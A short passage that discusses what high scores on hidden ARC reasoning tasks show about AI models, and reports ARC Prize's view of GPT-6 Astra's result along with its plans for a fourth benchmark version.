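The two explanations are compatible, as they are for people. Someone who has practised matrices knows what a row is and that each row probably follows the same rules, but still has to find the rules of the next item. The high scores on hidden ARC tasks are good evidence that current models can find a wide range of rules built from familiar concepts. They are weaker evidence that models can handle concepts absent from the training data, because the tasks were not designed to require such concepts.

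ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra's result does not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. The foundation plans to launch a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The scores from the first weeks should be the most informative, because the models will not yet have been trained on the format.
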